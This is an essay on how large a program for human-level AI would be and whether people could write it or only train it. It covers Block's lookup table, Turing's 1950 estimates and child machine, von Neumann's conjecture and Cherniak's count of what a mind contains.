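# How large a program for human-level intelligence would be, and whether it could be written by hand or only trained

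## What the size of a program means, and why it could matter more than speed

Human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a computer system that performs about as well as people across the range of mental tasks, needs both a fast enough machine and a program to run on it. Forecasts of its arrival have often concentrated on the machine. The forecaster estimates how many operations a human brain performs per second, then extends the trend in computer speeds to find the year when an affordable computer will match it. This gives a date for brain-equivalent hardware, but human-level AI will arrive then only if someone also has the program. Since the 1950s, a number of authors have doubted that anyone would, because they thought the program was too large or too complicated for people to write.

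With the right program, a computer a thousand times too slow would still give the right answers. A reply that takes a person ten seconds would take it nearly three hours, and engineers could work on shortening the wait. Without the program, even the fastest computer would do nothing of interest. Computer makers have supplied more speed for decades and sell it to anyone, but programmers have to write the code. If a thousand programmers each finish 10,000 lines a year, they need ten years to write a program of a hundred million lines and a century to write one of a billion, however fast their computers are. But if a machine can produce most of the program by adjusting itself on examples, faster hardware does shorten the delay, and size is no longer a separate obstacle.

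### Code, parameters and data

The "size" of a program can mean the amount of hand-written code, the number of parameters, or the amount of data. Hand-written code consists of the instructions and facts that people set down explicitly. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a neural network, a program that passes signals through layers of simple units and uses these numbers to weigh them. Training sets the parameters by adjusting them automatically until the network does well on its examples. Those examples are the data, and the equivalent for an animal is experience.

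Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes the division between learning procedure and weights in the terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. The learning procedure is typically "uniform", meaning that one fixed algorithm handles every case. The weights are "nonuniform advice", information that the finished system needs but the procedure does not contain. The latest models have about a trillion weights, which Fortnow regards as a lossy compression of the training data, hundreds of trillions of tokens (fragments of text of three or four bytes each). His blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) contrasts neural networks with the textbook method for finding the shortest route through a road network, which uses the same algorithm for twenty junctions as for twenty million. A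 neural network with new weights is in effect a new algorithm, even if its code has not changed.

A program's hand-written code can stay almost the same length while its number of parameters grows greatly. Changing the number of layers in a file from 10 to 100 adds one character to the code and creates roughly ten times as many parameters. Even the amount of hand-written code depends on what we count as part of the program, since a short script may use libraries and an operating system that took other people years to write.

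### Bits, lines and the shortest description

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. Computers usually store each character of program text in eight bits, so a line of about 40 characters takes about 320 bits uncompressed. A million such lines take about 320 million bits, or 40 megabytes.

That measure is generous because text is repetitive and a reader can guess much of it in advance. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses one bit of information per character of English and cites an upper bound of 1.75. At those rates, 40 characters of prose carry 40 to 70 bits. Program text is also repetitive, so 320 bits a line serves as a ceiling on what a typical line contributes.

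An object's description length is the number of bits in a given complete description of it. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program ("print 0 a million times"), but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can find this minimum length for every object. A working program proves that its length is enough, but a program a tenth as long might also work, so the size of a finished system is only an upper limit on what its task requires.

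Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Given a reliable automatic test of intelligence, a page of code could generate every possible program in order of length, run each one through the test, and eventually find a human-level one, if such a program exists. But the search would take longer than the universe will last. For reasons like this, Fortnow also uses a version that counts only programs whose running time stays within a fixed power of the length of the output.

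### Doing one thing at a time

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the brain roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons), all working at once. A program that simulates them on a serial device, which carries out one instruction at a time, need not be much longer than a description of the parallel original. The device keeps a list of the present state of every unit. For each unit in turn, it reads the states of the units that feed it, works out the next state and writes the result in a second list. When it has done this for every unit, it replaces the first list with the second and starts again.

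The loop that lets a serial machine step through the neurons might take ten lines, or about 3,200 bits, plus another 37 bits for a counter that can point to any of 10^11 neurons. The record of which neuron feeds which, and how strongly, may be enormous, but the parallel machine needs the same information. The serial machine is much slower, though. At a billion synapses a second, it takes 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, to go through 10^14 synapses once, and the brain does the equivalent in a few thousandths of a second.

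The general result behind this is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov reached independently in the 1960s. It states that, for any two general-purpose computers or programming languages, the shortest program for an object in one is longer than the shortest in the other by at most a fixed number of bits, which does not depend on the object. The proof is to write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Every program in the second language then runs on the first machine with the interpreter in front of it, so the fixed number is the interpreter's length. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interpreter is short, but when a serial machine imitates a parallel one, the interpreter relies mainly on the loop, which is short.

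In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain has time for only about a hundred successive neural steps when it recognises a face or a word. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and recognition takes a few hundred milliseconds. A conventional serial program would use far more instructions than that. If these timings are right, quick perception must involve very many units working in parallel for very few steps, rather than thousands of inferences in a row.

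A process that takes only a hundred steps may still need a long description. Each step may draw on billions of connections, each with its own strength, and a complete description would have to include them all. The hundred-step limit also doesn't rule out a serial computer doing the same thing, given the loop and enough time. And the limit applies to acts that last half a second. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper strings many such acts together, using the paper as memory. The neural networks behind today's leading models are built similarly. They are typically about a hundred layers deep, according to Fortnow, and they get past that limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, or by writing ordinary code and running it.

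### Block's lookup table

A machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined for another purpose shows what happens if one counts only the code when measuring a program's size. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) discusses Alan Turing's imitation game, a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. In a tidier version, the programmers draw up a tree with a branch for everything the judge might type and one reply on each branch. If they have worked carefully, the machine converses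 as well as a person, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its replies is the programmers'.

Ten lines of code are enough to read the input, add it to the record of the conversation, find that record in the table, and print the reply. But the table needs an entry for every input the judge could produce. If the judge's input carries about 1,000 bits over the whole test, that is up to 2^1000 entries, or about 10^301. A thousand bits is one minute of speech, by Shieber's figures of five bits a word and 200 words a minute, or five minutes of typing at 40 words a minute. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (McDermott 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*), and a Planck length is some twenty orders of magnitude smaller than a proton.

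Counts that include unlikely inputs are even higher. Block considered a figure of 10^1500 strings for an hour of conversation, assuming a hundred sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each. McDermott finds 7.3 × 10^988 possible inputs for a single turn of 500 characters, nearly all of them gibberish, and about 10^367 if the judge must mostly use 10,000 common words. Fifty turns with 10^367 possible inputs each give 10^18,350 possible sequences (McDermott prints 10^17,500, apparently by mistake).

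Shieber turned the question round and asked how long a test a table could survive. If a store of radius r can hold αr³ bits, where α stands for the density of storage, and the judge produces β bits a second, then the table runs out of room after log₂(αr³)/β seconds. Because of the logarithm, a store a thousand times as large lasts for ten more bits of conversation, or about 0.6 of a second. Shieber's results for various stores are these:

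| Store | Density | Longest test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The universe, with a radius based on its age | 1 bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times that radius | 1 bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| As far as light travels during the test | 1 bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| The size of the Earth | 1 bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 1 bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
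| One mile in radius | 1 terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The 27-second limit arises because a reply from any further away would arrive after the test was over.

Block had an answer to objections of this type. He was attacking a definition, the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He needed only a logically possible exception to refute it, though he also said the tapes might fit inside a head if matter somewhere turned out to be infinitely divisible. His argument seems fair enough as philosophy, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because nobody will have the program by a given date if nobody can store it.

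Other replies challenge the thought experiment itself. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. McDermott's objection is more relevant to size, because it concerns the origin of the table. Block's programmers think up the replies themselves. But if someone had a program that modelled a human mind, a computer could fill in the table by running that program on every possible input and recording the answers. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the program, with all the computation done in advance, and McDermott concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that it is intelligent.

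If a compact program generates a table, the table's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of that program plus a short loop over the inputs. A table with 10^301 entries can therefore have a short description, and listing every entry is a very wasteful way to represent it.

A fair comparison of two systems' sizes counts the complete description of each, meaning the code and any facts, weights or stored replies it needs to work. If human conversation were handled by a lookup table, counting only the code would make it a ten-line program, and counting the entries would make it larger than the universe. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an online essay, gives a smaller example. A table that covers a hundred inputs of a billion bits each, with outputs of the same length, needs at least 200 billion bits, while a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs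 one tries.

Block's paper also describes a less famous machine, which simulates a person by computing the path of every particle in the body, or just the changing state of every neuron. The equations are short and the machine solves the same ones over and over, so it doesn't need to be larger for an hour of conversation than for a minute. Nearly all of its description is the starting state, which someone would have to measure in a living brain rather than write by hand or find by training.

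### Why a compact program needs structure

The computer scientist Hector Levesque has a simpler example, which 3:AM Magazine recounts. A book listing the answer to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10^200 entries, because the input has 200 digits. The method that children learn at school fits in a few lines, because each column affects the next only through the carry. Levesque used the example in 2009 to reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese. Levesque argued that even in a simpler room, where the task is addition, nothing could produce the required behaviour without appropriate mental qualities.

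Aaronson reports that other critics of Searle made a similar argument about whole conversations. They agreed that a giant table of answers would not understand them, but said that such a table is a fiction. To explain how a compact and efficient program could pass the test, they argued, one would have to suppose that it contained representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson is reluctant to derive a criterion for consciousness from this, but the engineering point does not need one. A program of feasible length cannot store an answer to every question, so it must work answers out from regularities in language and the world, and those regularities have to get into the program somehow.

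Aaronson uses the table to answer people who say that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. Any conversation that humans can have is finite, so a finite table could in principle conduct it. A sceptic therefore has to argue about the resources a program would need. The strongest claim of this kind would be that every program able to pass needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, in which case no program could do much better than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it even if it is true.

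A milder version, which Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai, is closer to the worry about hand-written AI. An efficient program may exist but take exponential resources to find, so humans might never manage to write it. The brain is evidence against the extreme form of this idea, provided an efficient program could imitate the brain, because evolution did find it. How strongly it counts against milder forms is hard to say. Simulated evolution often reaches good solutions in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but according to Aaronson, theorists are nowhere close to being able to calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time for evolving a brain.

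### What "emergent" means

Writers who doubt that people could write a human-level program often say that intelligence must be emergent, but they mean different things by this. Some mean that it comes from training, evolution or an organism's development, without a designer specifying it in detail. Others mean that its makers do not understand how it works. In language model research, the word often describes an ability that small models lack and that appears abruptly in larger ones. The first meaning is the relevant one here because the dispute is over whether people can specify a human-level program in detail or can only train or evolve one.

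Programs that nobody specified in detail are often poorly understood, because people who write a line of code usually know what they want it to do, while an automatic adjustment comes with no such explanation. But a program can lack a detailed specification and still be easy to understand. When a computer fits a straight line to the heights and weights of a thousand people, it sets two numbers that nobody typed in and that anyone who can read a graph understands. Code written by hand can also be poorly understood. A bank may depend on millions of lines that its staff wrote over forty years and that no one still employed there can explain. If researchers later work out what a trained network's weights do, they will understand the network even though nobody wrote it.

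## Turing's estimate of 1950: sixty programmers for fifty years, or a machine that learns

Alan Turing expected someone to program a computer to play the imitation game, and he tried to estimate how large the program would be. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions.

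That is a low bar for human-level intelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a chatbot called Eugene Goostman that convinced 33% of the judges it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, which made people readier to forgive its mistakes and ignorance. Turing seems to have had something more demanding in mind when he discussed the size of the program, because he wrote of playing the game satisfactorily and of imitating an adult mind.

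### Storage and speed

Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing inclined to the lower figures, and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small part of the total and that most of the rest held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, "at any rate against a blind man", meaning a human competitor who also had no store of visual impressions. That figure is half the 2 × 10^9 digits he gave for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

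The step from the brain's total to 10^9 is a guess, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. The low end of his range also looks doubtful. Trazzi and Yampolskiy multiply 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each to get 5 × 10^14 synapses. At one bit per synapse, that is near the top of the range, though they note that a synapse may hold several bits and that synapses are not fully independent of one another. But a count of synapses doesn't show how much of the brain a conversation uses, and the 10^9 depends on that. After Turing, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak tried to count what a mind contains instead. Today's leading language models, with about a trillion weights, take up at least a thousand times as many bits as Turing estimated.

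Trazzi and Yampolskiy also read Turing as proposing 10^7 digits for the game, but he wrote only that existing techniques could provide a store of that size. The computer he was using at Manchester held about 165,000 digits. A store of 10^7 digits was sixty times its capacity and one of 10^9 was six thousand times, but he expected engineers to build stores that large.

Turing thought the machines were probably fast enough already, and that the problem was mainly one of programming. Their parts that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which he called a "margin of safety". But that margin compares one component with one nerve cell. A serial machine would have to update 10^11 neurons in turn, so even with this margin it would run a hundred million times slower than the brain. The margin is enough only if conversation takes far fewer operations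 than the brain performs. That may be true, but Turing gave no estimate in his paper of the operations needed.

### The labour calculation

Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he wrote, about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years of steady work, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The multiplication is:

1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years = 1.095 × 10^9 digits

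With 250 working days a year, the total falls to 7.5 × 10^8, still close enough to 10^9 for a rough estimate. The arithmetic is right if he meant binary digits, the unit he used for storage. A thousand decimal digits a day would give more than three times as many bits.

A store of 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, enough for about 3 million lines of program text at 320 bits a line. Turing's own example of an instruction is the ten-figure number 6809430217, an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and put the result in position 4302. Ten decimal figures take about 33 bits, so the thousand bits of program he wrote a day come to about 30 such instructions, and the whole program would have about 30 million.

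If Turing's estimate of the size is about right, the program is short enough for people to write by hand. A thousand programmers who each finish 10,000 lines a year would write three million lines in about four months. If a line carries only 40 to 70 bits, the same 10^9 bits would take 14 to 25 million lines, and those programmers would need up to two and a half years.

Most of the labour in Turing's calculation goes into deciding what the instructions should be. A typist copying printed text at 40 words a minute enters about 1,900 bits each minute, almost twice what Turing wrote in a day. One typist could fill the store with existing text in four or five working years, whereas his sixty programmers would need 3,000 working years between them. But a machine with half an encyclopaedia in its store still needs instructions for using it in conversation, and no such instructions existed to copy.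 The condition about the waste-paper basket is also optimistic, since it assumes that sixty people know what to write and get it right the first time.

In 1946 Turing already expected that turning every known process into instructions would take a great deal of work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. He thought the work would be fascinating, because people could hand over any part that became mechanical to the machine itself. By 1950 he wanted to hand over much more than the mechanical parts, and after giving his figures he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

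### The child machine

Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers might have to supply only the initial state. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that something like it would be easy to program. He assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

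Turing was already considering machines that learn in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unpublished report from that year in which he discussed "unorganised machines", nets of simple logical components that a teacher could train for a particular job. He wanted to run both the machines and the teaching policy as programs on a computer. The experimenter would leave the system running for some time, then interrupt it to check its progress, like an inspector of schools.

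The simplest teaching method in the 1950 paper uses rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a real success because his teaching methods were too unorthodox.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. If a teacher can communicate only through them, each one gives the pupil at most one binary digit. Turing remarked that a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end. To fill 10^9 digits of storage, the teacher would have to give a reward or punishment every second for almost 32 years.

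The machine therefore also needs to take orders in some language. In one design, it starts with a complete system of logic and is built to carry out any order it derives from its stored facts. When the teacher tells it to do its homework, it records that the teacher said so. Its stored facts already include that everything the teacher says is true, so it derives the order and starts on the homework. This design requires much more hand-written material than a machine that starts out as simple as possible, and Turing did not choose between them.

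Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules of operation describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so can never change. He agreed that those rules stay fixed, but said that learning changes other, less ambitious rules that are valid only temporarily. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. Neural networks have the same division, with a fixed learning procedure and weights that change during training.

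Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, people try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing was willing to give this up, and earlier in the paper he had said that he wanted to allow working machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operated.

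In theory, the method saves nearly all of the 3,000 working years. But Turing gave no figure for the size of the child program. If it took 2 per cent of the adult's digits, his sixty workers would need a year to write each version from scratch, and he did not expect the first version to be good. He proposed to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's design as the hereditary material, changes in the design as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. But if each version needed fifteen years of schooling before anyone could judge it, three failures would take up forty-five of the fifty years.

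Faster hardware would speed up learning from stored lessons, though Turing thought the imitation game itself didn't require it. A machine that depends on a human teacher would still have to wait for the teacher.

Turing also left open how long the search for good behaviour would take. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and preferred random trials to systematic ones. He illustrated the two methods with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only one is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, but drawing at random takes about 150 tries on average, so his example favours systematic search. He argued for random trials because a great many programs would probably satisfy the teacher, while a systematic search might first have to get through an enormous region that contains none of them.

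### Turing's Wager

People might also try to work out the program of an existing mind by observing its behaviour. A passage in Turing's paper, which later writers have called Turing's Wager, bears on this approach. Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He wrote that we could never be sure we had searched long enough to conclude that there were no such laws. He described a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and he took a thousand years as a reasonable time for the attempt.

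At one reply every two seconds, an observer would collect about 1.6 × 10^10 replies in a thousand years. There are 10^16 possible questions, so the next question would almost never be one that had already been answered. If a unit of storage is one bit and different programs give unrelated answers, about twenty replies contain enough information to single out one program from the 2^1000 possible ones, because each sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits. But an observer with no clue to the program's structure could find it only by trying one candidate after another.

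Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, apply the argument to the brain, which receives tens of thousands of inputs and processes them in far more complicated ways. They credit Turing with the claim that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years. Turing's paper contains no such estimate. He gave the thousand-year figure only for the Manchester program, to show that laws of behaviour can exist without anyone being able to find them.

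Neuroscientists can observe more than replies. They can measure blood oxygen levels and the firing of neurons inside the brain, and Thwaites and colleagues accept that this makes the task easier, just as measuring the charge on components inside the Manchester computer would have ruled out many candidate programs. Supercomputers can also test thousands of candidates a second. But Thwaites and colleagues argue that somebody has to propose the candidates first, and that few people have proposed equations for abilities such as recognising faces or understanding language. They also think there are so many possible equations that neither sharper imaging nor faster computers will help much in the foreseeable future. They regard the task as extremely slow, but not impossible, and recommend modelling small parts of the brain for particular medical or technical purposes.

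Their argument from the number of candidates seems too strong. Anyone who could read the Manchester computer's store directly would have all 1,000 digits and would not need to search for them. Whether a search is needed depends on how much detail a measurement captures. Measurements of the brain still capture very little, since blood oxygen levels reflect the combined activity of many thousands of neurons and not the strength of any one connection.

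Besides, a player of the imitation game only has to reply as some person might, not reproduce anyone's exact program. Turing presumably chose a program whose answers to similar numbers had nothing obvious in common. But people tend to give similar answers to similar questions, so a learner can often predict new replies from old ones. The Wager gives us reason to doubt that anyone will deduce the mind's own program from its behaviour, but much less reason to doubt that training on that behaviour could produce a different program that does as well.

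### Von Neumann's conjecture

Even a programmer who knew every connection in the brain would want a shorter description of what it does than a list of those connections. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a September 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that a shorter description always exists. He began with a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had proved that if someone can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some finite network of idealised neurons can carry it out. This refutes the claim that no mechanism could do what the brain does, provided that people can supply such a description.

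Von Neumann's example was the recognition of triangles. A triangle with straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved or incomplete sides, or that are indicated only by shading. The description gets longer with every such case, and its boundaries remain vague. Triangles are also a tiny part of what people can recognise as visually similar. Von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a full definition of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or an impractical number. He thought the simplest definition might be the pattern of connections in the visual brain itself.

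If he was right, people cannot write a program for vision in the usual way. Programmers normally start from a statement of what the program should do, which is much shorter than the program, and work out the steps from it. For vision, no shorter statement would exist, and they would have to write something as long as a full description of the wiring. In lectures the following year, von Neumann estimated that about 2 billion switching elements in the brain did nothing but organise what the eyes see. It takes 31 bits to pick out one element among 2 billion, so listing just one connection for each would take 62 billion bits. Turing's sixty workers would need about 3,000 years to write that list, and real neurons have thousands of connections each. Turing's estimate of 10^9 bits largely avoids this problem because it left out visual impressions.

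The conjecture doesn't rule out a machine that acquires such wiring by learning. A learning program and a record of everything it learned from together completely describe the resulting wiring. If the record is long enough, that description can be as long as the wiring even though people wrote only a short program.

Von Neumann suggested this only as a possibility. He said that some results in modern logic pointed the same way, and in 1949 he named a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. When the editor of the later lectures asked Gödel about it, Gödel replied that the theorem shows that describing what a mechanism does may require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism itself, but that it implies nothing about which description takes more symbols.

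Trautteur (1972), in *Prediction, Complexity and Randomness*, made the conjecture precise for Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical logic. It then states that, above some level of complexity, it is always harder to describe what a machine does than how it is made. Trautteur measured the difficulty of describing how a machine is made by its size, and the difficulty of describing what it does by the size of the smallest machine that can predict its output ahead of time. In this form the conjecture is false. However high one sets the level, some machines above it have smaller predictors, since one can take a predictable machine and add useless parts to it. But infinitely many machines have no smaller predictor. The visual brain's complexity alone therefore doesn't settle which group it belongs to. A long and fruitless search for a short description wouldn't settle it either,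 since one might still exist.

Vision researchers still disagree about whether what a visual system computes can be treated separately from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed this separation in the 1970s. If the separation works, a short account of what the system computes may be possible without describing the algorithm or the hardware. But Poggio himself questioned it 42 years later, according to *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*. The paper also reviews a dispute over whether trained networks are good models of the visual brain. Even if a trained network were an excellent model, that would not confirm von Neumann's conjecture, since a much smaller model might do as well.

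## Cherniak's count of what a mind contains, 1988

Von Neumann doubted that people could describe everything they recognise in any practical number of volumes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that for much of everyday life no number would be enough. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that digital computers need facts in separate, unambiguous pieces, and that nobody can finish listing the facts that bear on an ordinary decision. In one of his examples, a machine that bets on horses knows each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than the average tipster. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just quarrelled with its owner, and such a fact occasionally decides the race. The machine could never finish examining every fact that might be relevant, and if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent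 person.

Dreyfus didn't think another program could pick out the relevant facts, because that program would need its own way of determining what was relevant, and so on without end unless a programmer stepped in. He thought people managed by keeping such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness without considering them one at a time. People usually learn such skills from examples and use them without appealing to rules. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but said that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long.

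### Papert's reply and Minsky's million

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade of computing, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. He had also said that computers take too long to search enormous lists, as if one had to read a whole telephone directory to find a number, when alphabetical order makes that unnecessary.

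The telephone directory is only part of an answer to the horse-racing example. Alphabetical order helps someone who already has a name to look up, but it doesn't prompt a machine to look up goldenrod. Papert's stronger argument was that Dreyfus exaggerated what people can do. Most people at the races don't know about the allergy either, so a machine that missed it would do no worse than they do.

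In a section called "The Size of Intelligence", Papert asked what stood in the way of a mildly intelligent robot and distinguished four kinds of barrier. A Turing Barrier is something no finite machine can do, and a Theory Barrier is a gap in what researchers know. An Economic Barrier is a lack of money for, say, a hundred man-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits. A People Barrier is a shortage of talented people with the right knowledge. Turing also estimated a billion bits for the imitation game, but a hundred man-years is a thirtieth of the labour he calculated.

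According to Papert, Dreyfus saw a Turing Barrier. The more romantic researchers in cybernetics saw only a Theory Barrier, because they expected intelligence to appear once someone built a machine with the right property, such as random connections or the ability to organise itself. Papert thought that intelligence came from knowledge and from operations on it that people can define. A robot that sees has to know about shadows, perspective and what makes things stable, among many other things, perhaps more than one programmer could supply. An intelligent program would therefore have to be large, and the main barriers would be money and people. He described intelligence as "emergent from knowledge", meaning that it would take a great deal of programming, not that only training or evolution could produce it. Each of the experiments that Dreyfus counted as failures had taken less programming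 than a new programming language does.

Papert gave no figure for the total, but his colleague Marvin Minsky wrote in a 1968 book that a million "elements of knowledge" would be enough for a machine with "very great intelligence", as quoted in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988). In 1974 Minsky and Papert contrasted the search for knowledge with what they called the power strategy, which looks for new kinds of computers or better general methods of search. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes the field as having moved from the power strategy to one based on knowledge.

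Minsky later raised his figure to a few dozen million. In *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, part of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he guessed that a person knows perhaps a million things in each important area of life. He found it easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred.

### Three million elements

Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, estimated the size of the mind by adding up its contents item by item. He assumed, as was common in cognitive science, that a major part of the mind consists of rules and stored representations, rather like a program, which is a text and so has a length. He counted stored facts along with instructions because he thought errors in either were about equally hard to deal with.

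| Part of the mind | Elements | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary | 100,000 | 50,000 words and 50,000 concepts |
| Encyclopedia | 100,000 | As many entries as the dictionary |
| Episodic memory | 2,000,000 | One lasting memory for every ten waking minutes |
| Goals | 100,000 | Same order of size as the encyclopedia |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 | Chinese characters, chess positions, faces, places |
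| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 | Same as vision |
| Patterns of movement | 200,000 | Same as vision |
| Total | 2,900,000 | Rounded to 3 million |

A high-school graduate typically uses about 10,000 words, but a good reader understands at least four times as many. Cherniak therefore allowed for a vocabulary as large as an abridged dictionary, and an equally large store of concepts for an internal language of thought. For general facts and common sense, he added a mental encyclopedia with as many entries as the words and concepts together, about the size of a real encyclopedia.

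Episodic memory, the record of a person's own experiences, makes up more than two thirds of the total. Cherniak supposed that people learn something new every minute of their waking lives:

70 years × 365 days × 1,440 minutes = 36.8 million minutes

Dreamless sleep takes up a third of this, leaving 24.5 million. If people forget nine tenths of what they learn, they keep about 2.5 million memories, which he entered as 2 million. He cited experiments in which people saw more than 2,500 pictures, one every ten seconds, and recognised them almost perfectly an hour later. In another study, some people still recognised pictures with 60 per cent accuracy days after seeing 10,000 of them. Neither result shows how many memories last a lifetime, so the figure of nine tenths is a guess.

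Cherniak had even less evidence for the number of goals, and made that store about as large as the encyclopedia. He had some evidence for vision. A well-read person can learn 50,000 Chinese characters, and chess experts seem to recognise about 30,000 board positions. He imagined a chess player who reads Chinese, knows many faces and can find the way around town, and allowed this person 200,000 visual patterns. He reused that number for the other senses and for movement.

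The table has no separate line for know-how. Cherniak counted skills and rules of thumb among the stored facts, although Dreyfus said people could not write them down as facts.

### Room in the cortex

Cherniak regarded his total as reliable to within a couple of orders of magnitude at best, and worked with a range of 1 to 10 million elements. To check it, he asked whether 10 million would fit in a brain. He credited the cerebral cortex with 10 billion neurons and about 5,000 synapses for each, or 5 × 10^13 synapses. If a fifth of them store elements, each element has a million:

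(5 × 10^13 ÷ 5) ÷ 10^7 = 10^6 synapses

At one bit per synapse, each element gets a million bits, or about 60 typed pages. An index number that identifies one of 10 million elements takes only 24 bits, so there is plenty of room. The 80 million volumes of the Library of Congress, at 300 pages each, would not fit.

This check is weak because a fifth of the synapses can store index numbers for about 250 billion elements, so a count 25,000 times too high could also have passed. But Cherniak claimed only that his estimate was "not entirely unrealistic", and the check supports that.

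### A billion statements and ten million bugs

Near the end of the article, Cherniak imagines a system of 10 million elements with 100 statements each. He doesn't give the total, which is 10^9 statements. If each statement is a line of code, writing the program would take a thousand programmers a century. At 320 bits a line, it would take up 40 gigabytes, about 320 times Turing's estimate. The figure of 100 statements is another guess, and the cortex would have room for about 3,000 lines per element.

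Cherniak compared the 10^9 statements with the software then planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which followed President Reagan's 1983 call for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The software would have to track missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. Estimates ran to about 10 million lines, a hundredth of Cherniak's figure.

David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned in 1985 from the panel that advised on the project's computing. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he first explained why software is unreliable. In many older kinds of machine, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can trust the cases between the ones they test. But a program may behave quite differently after a single bit changes. Computer hardware also has separate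 states, but it consists largely of repeated small circuits, and engineers can test each kind completely. Programs have far more states and little repetition.

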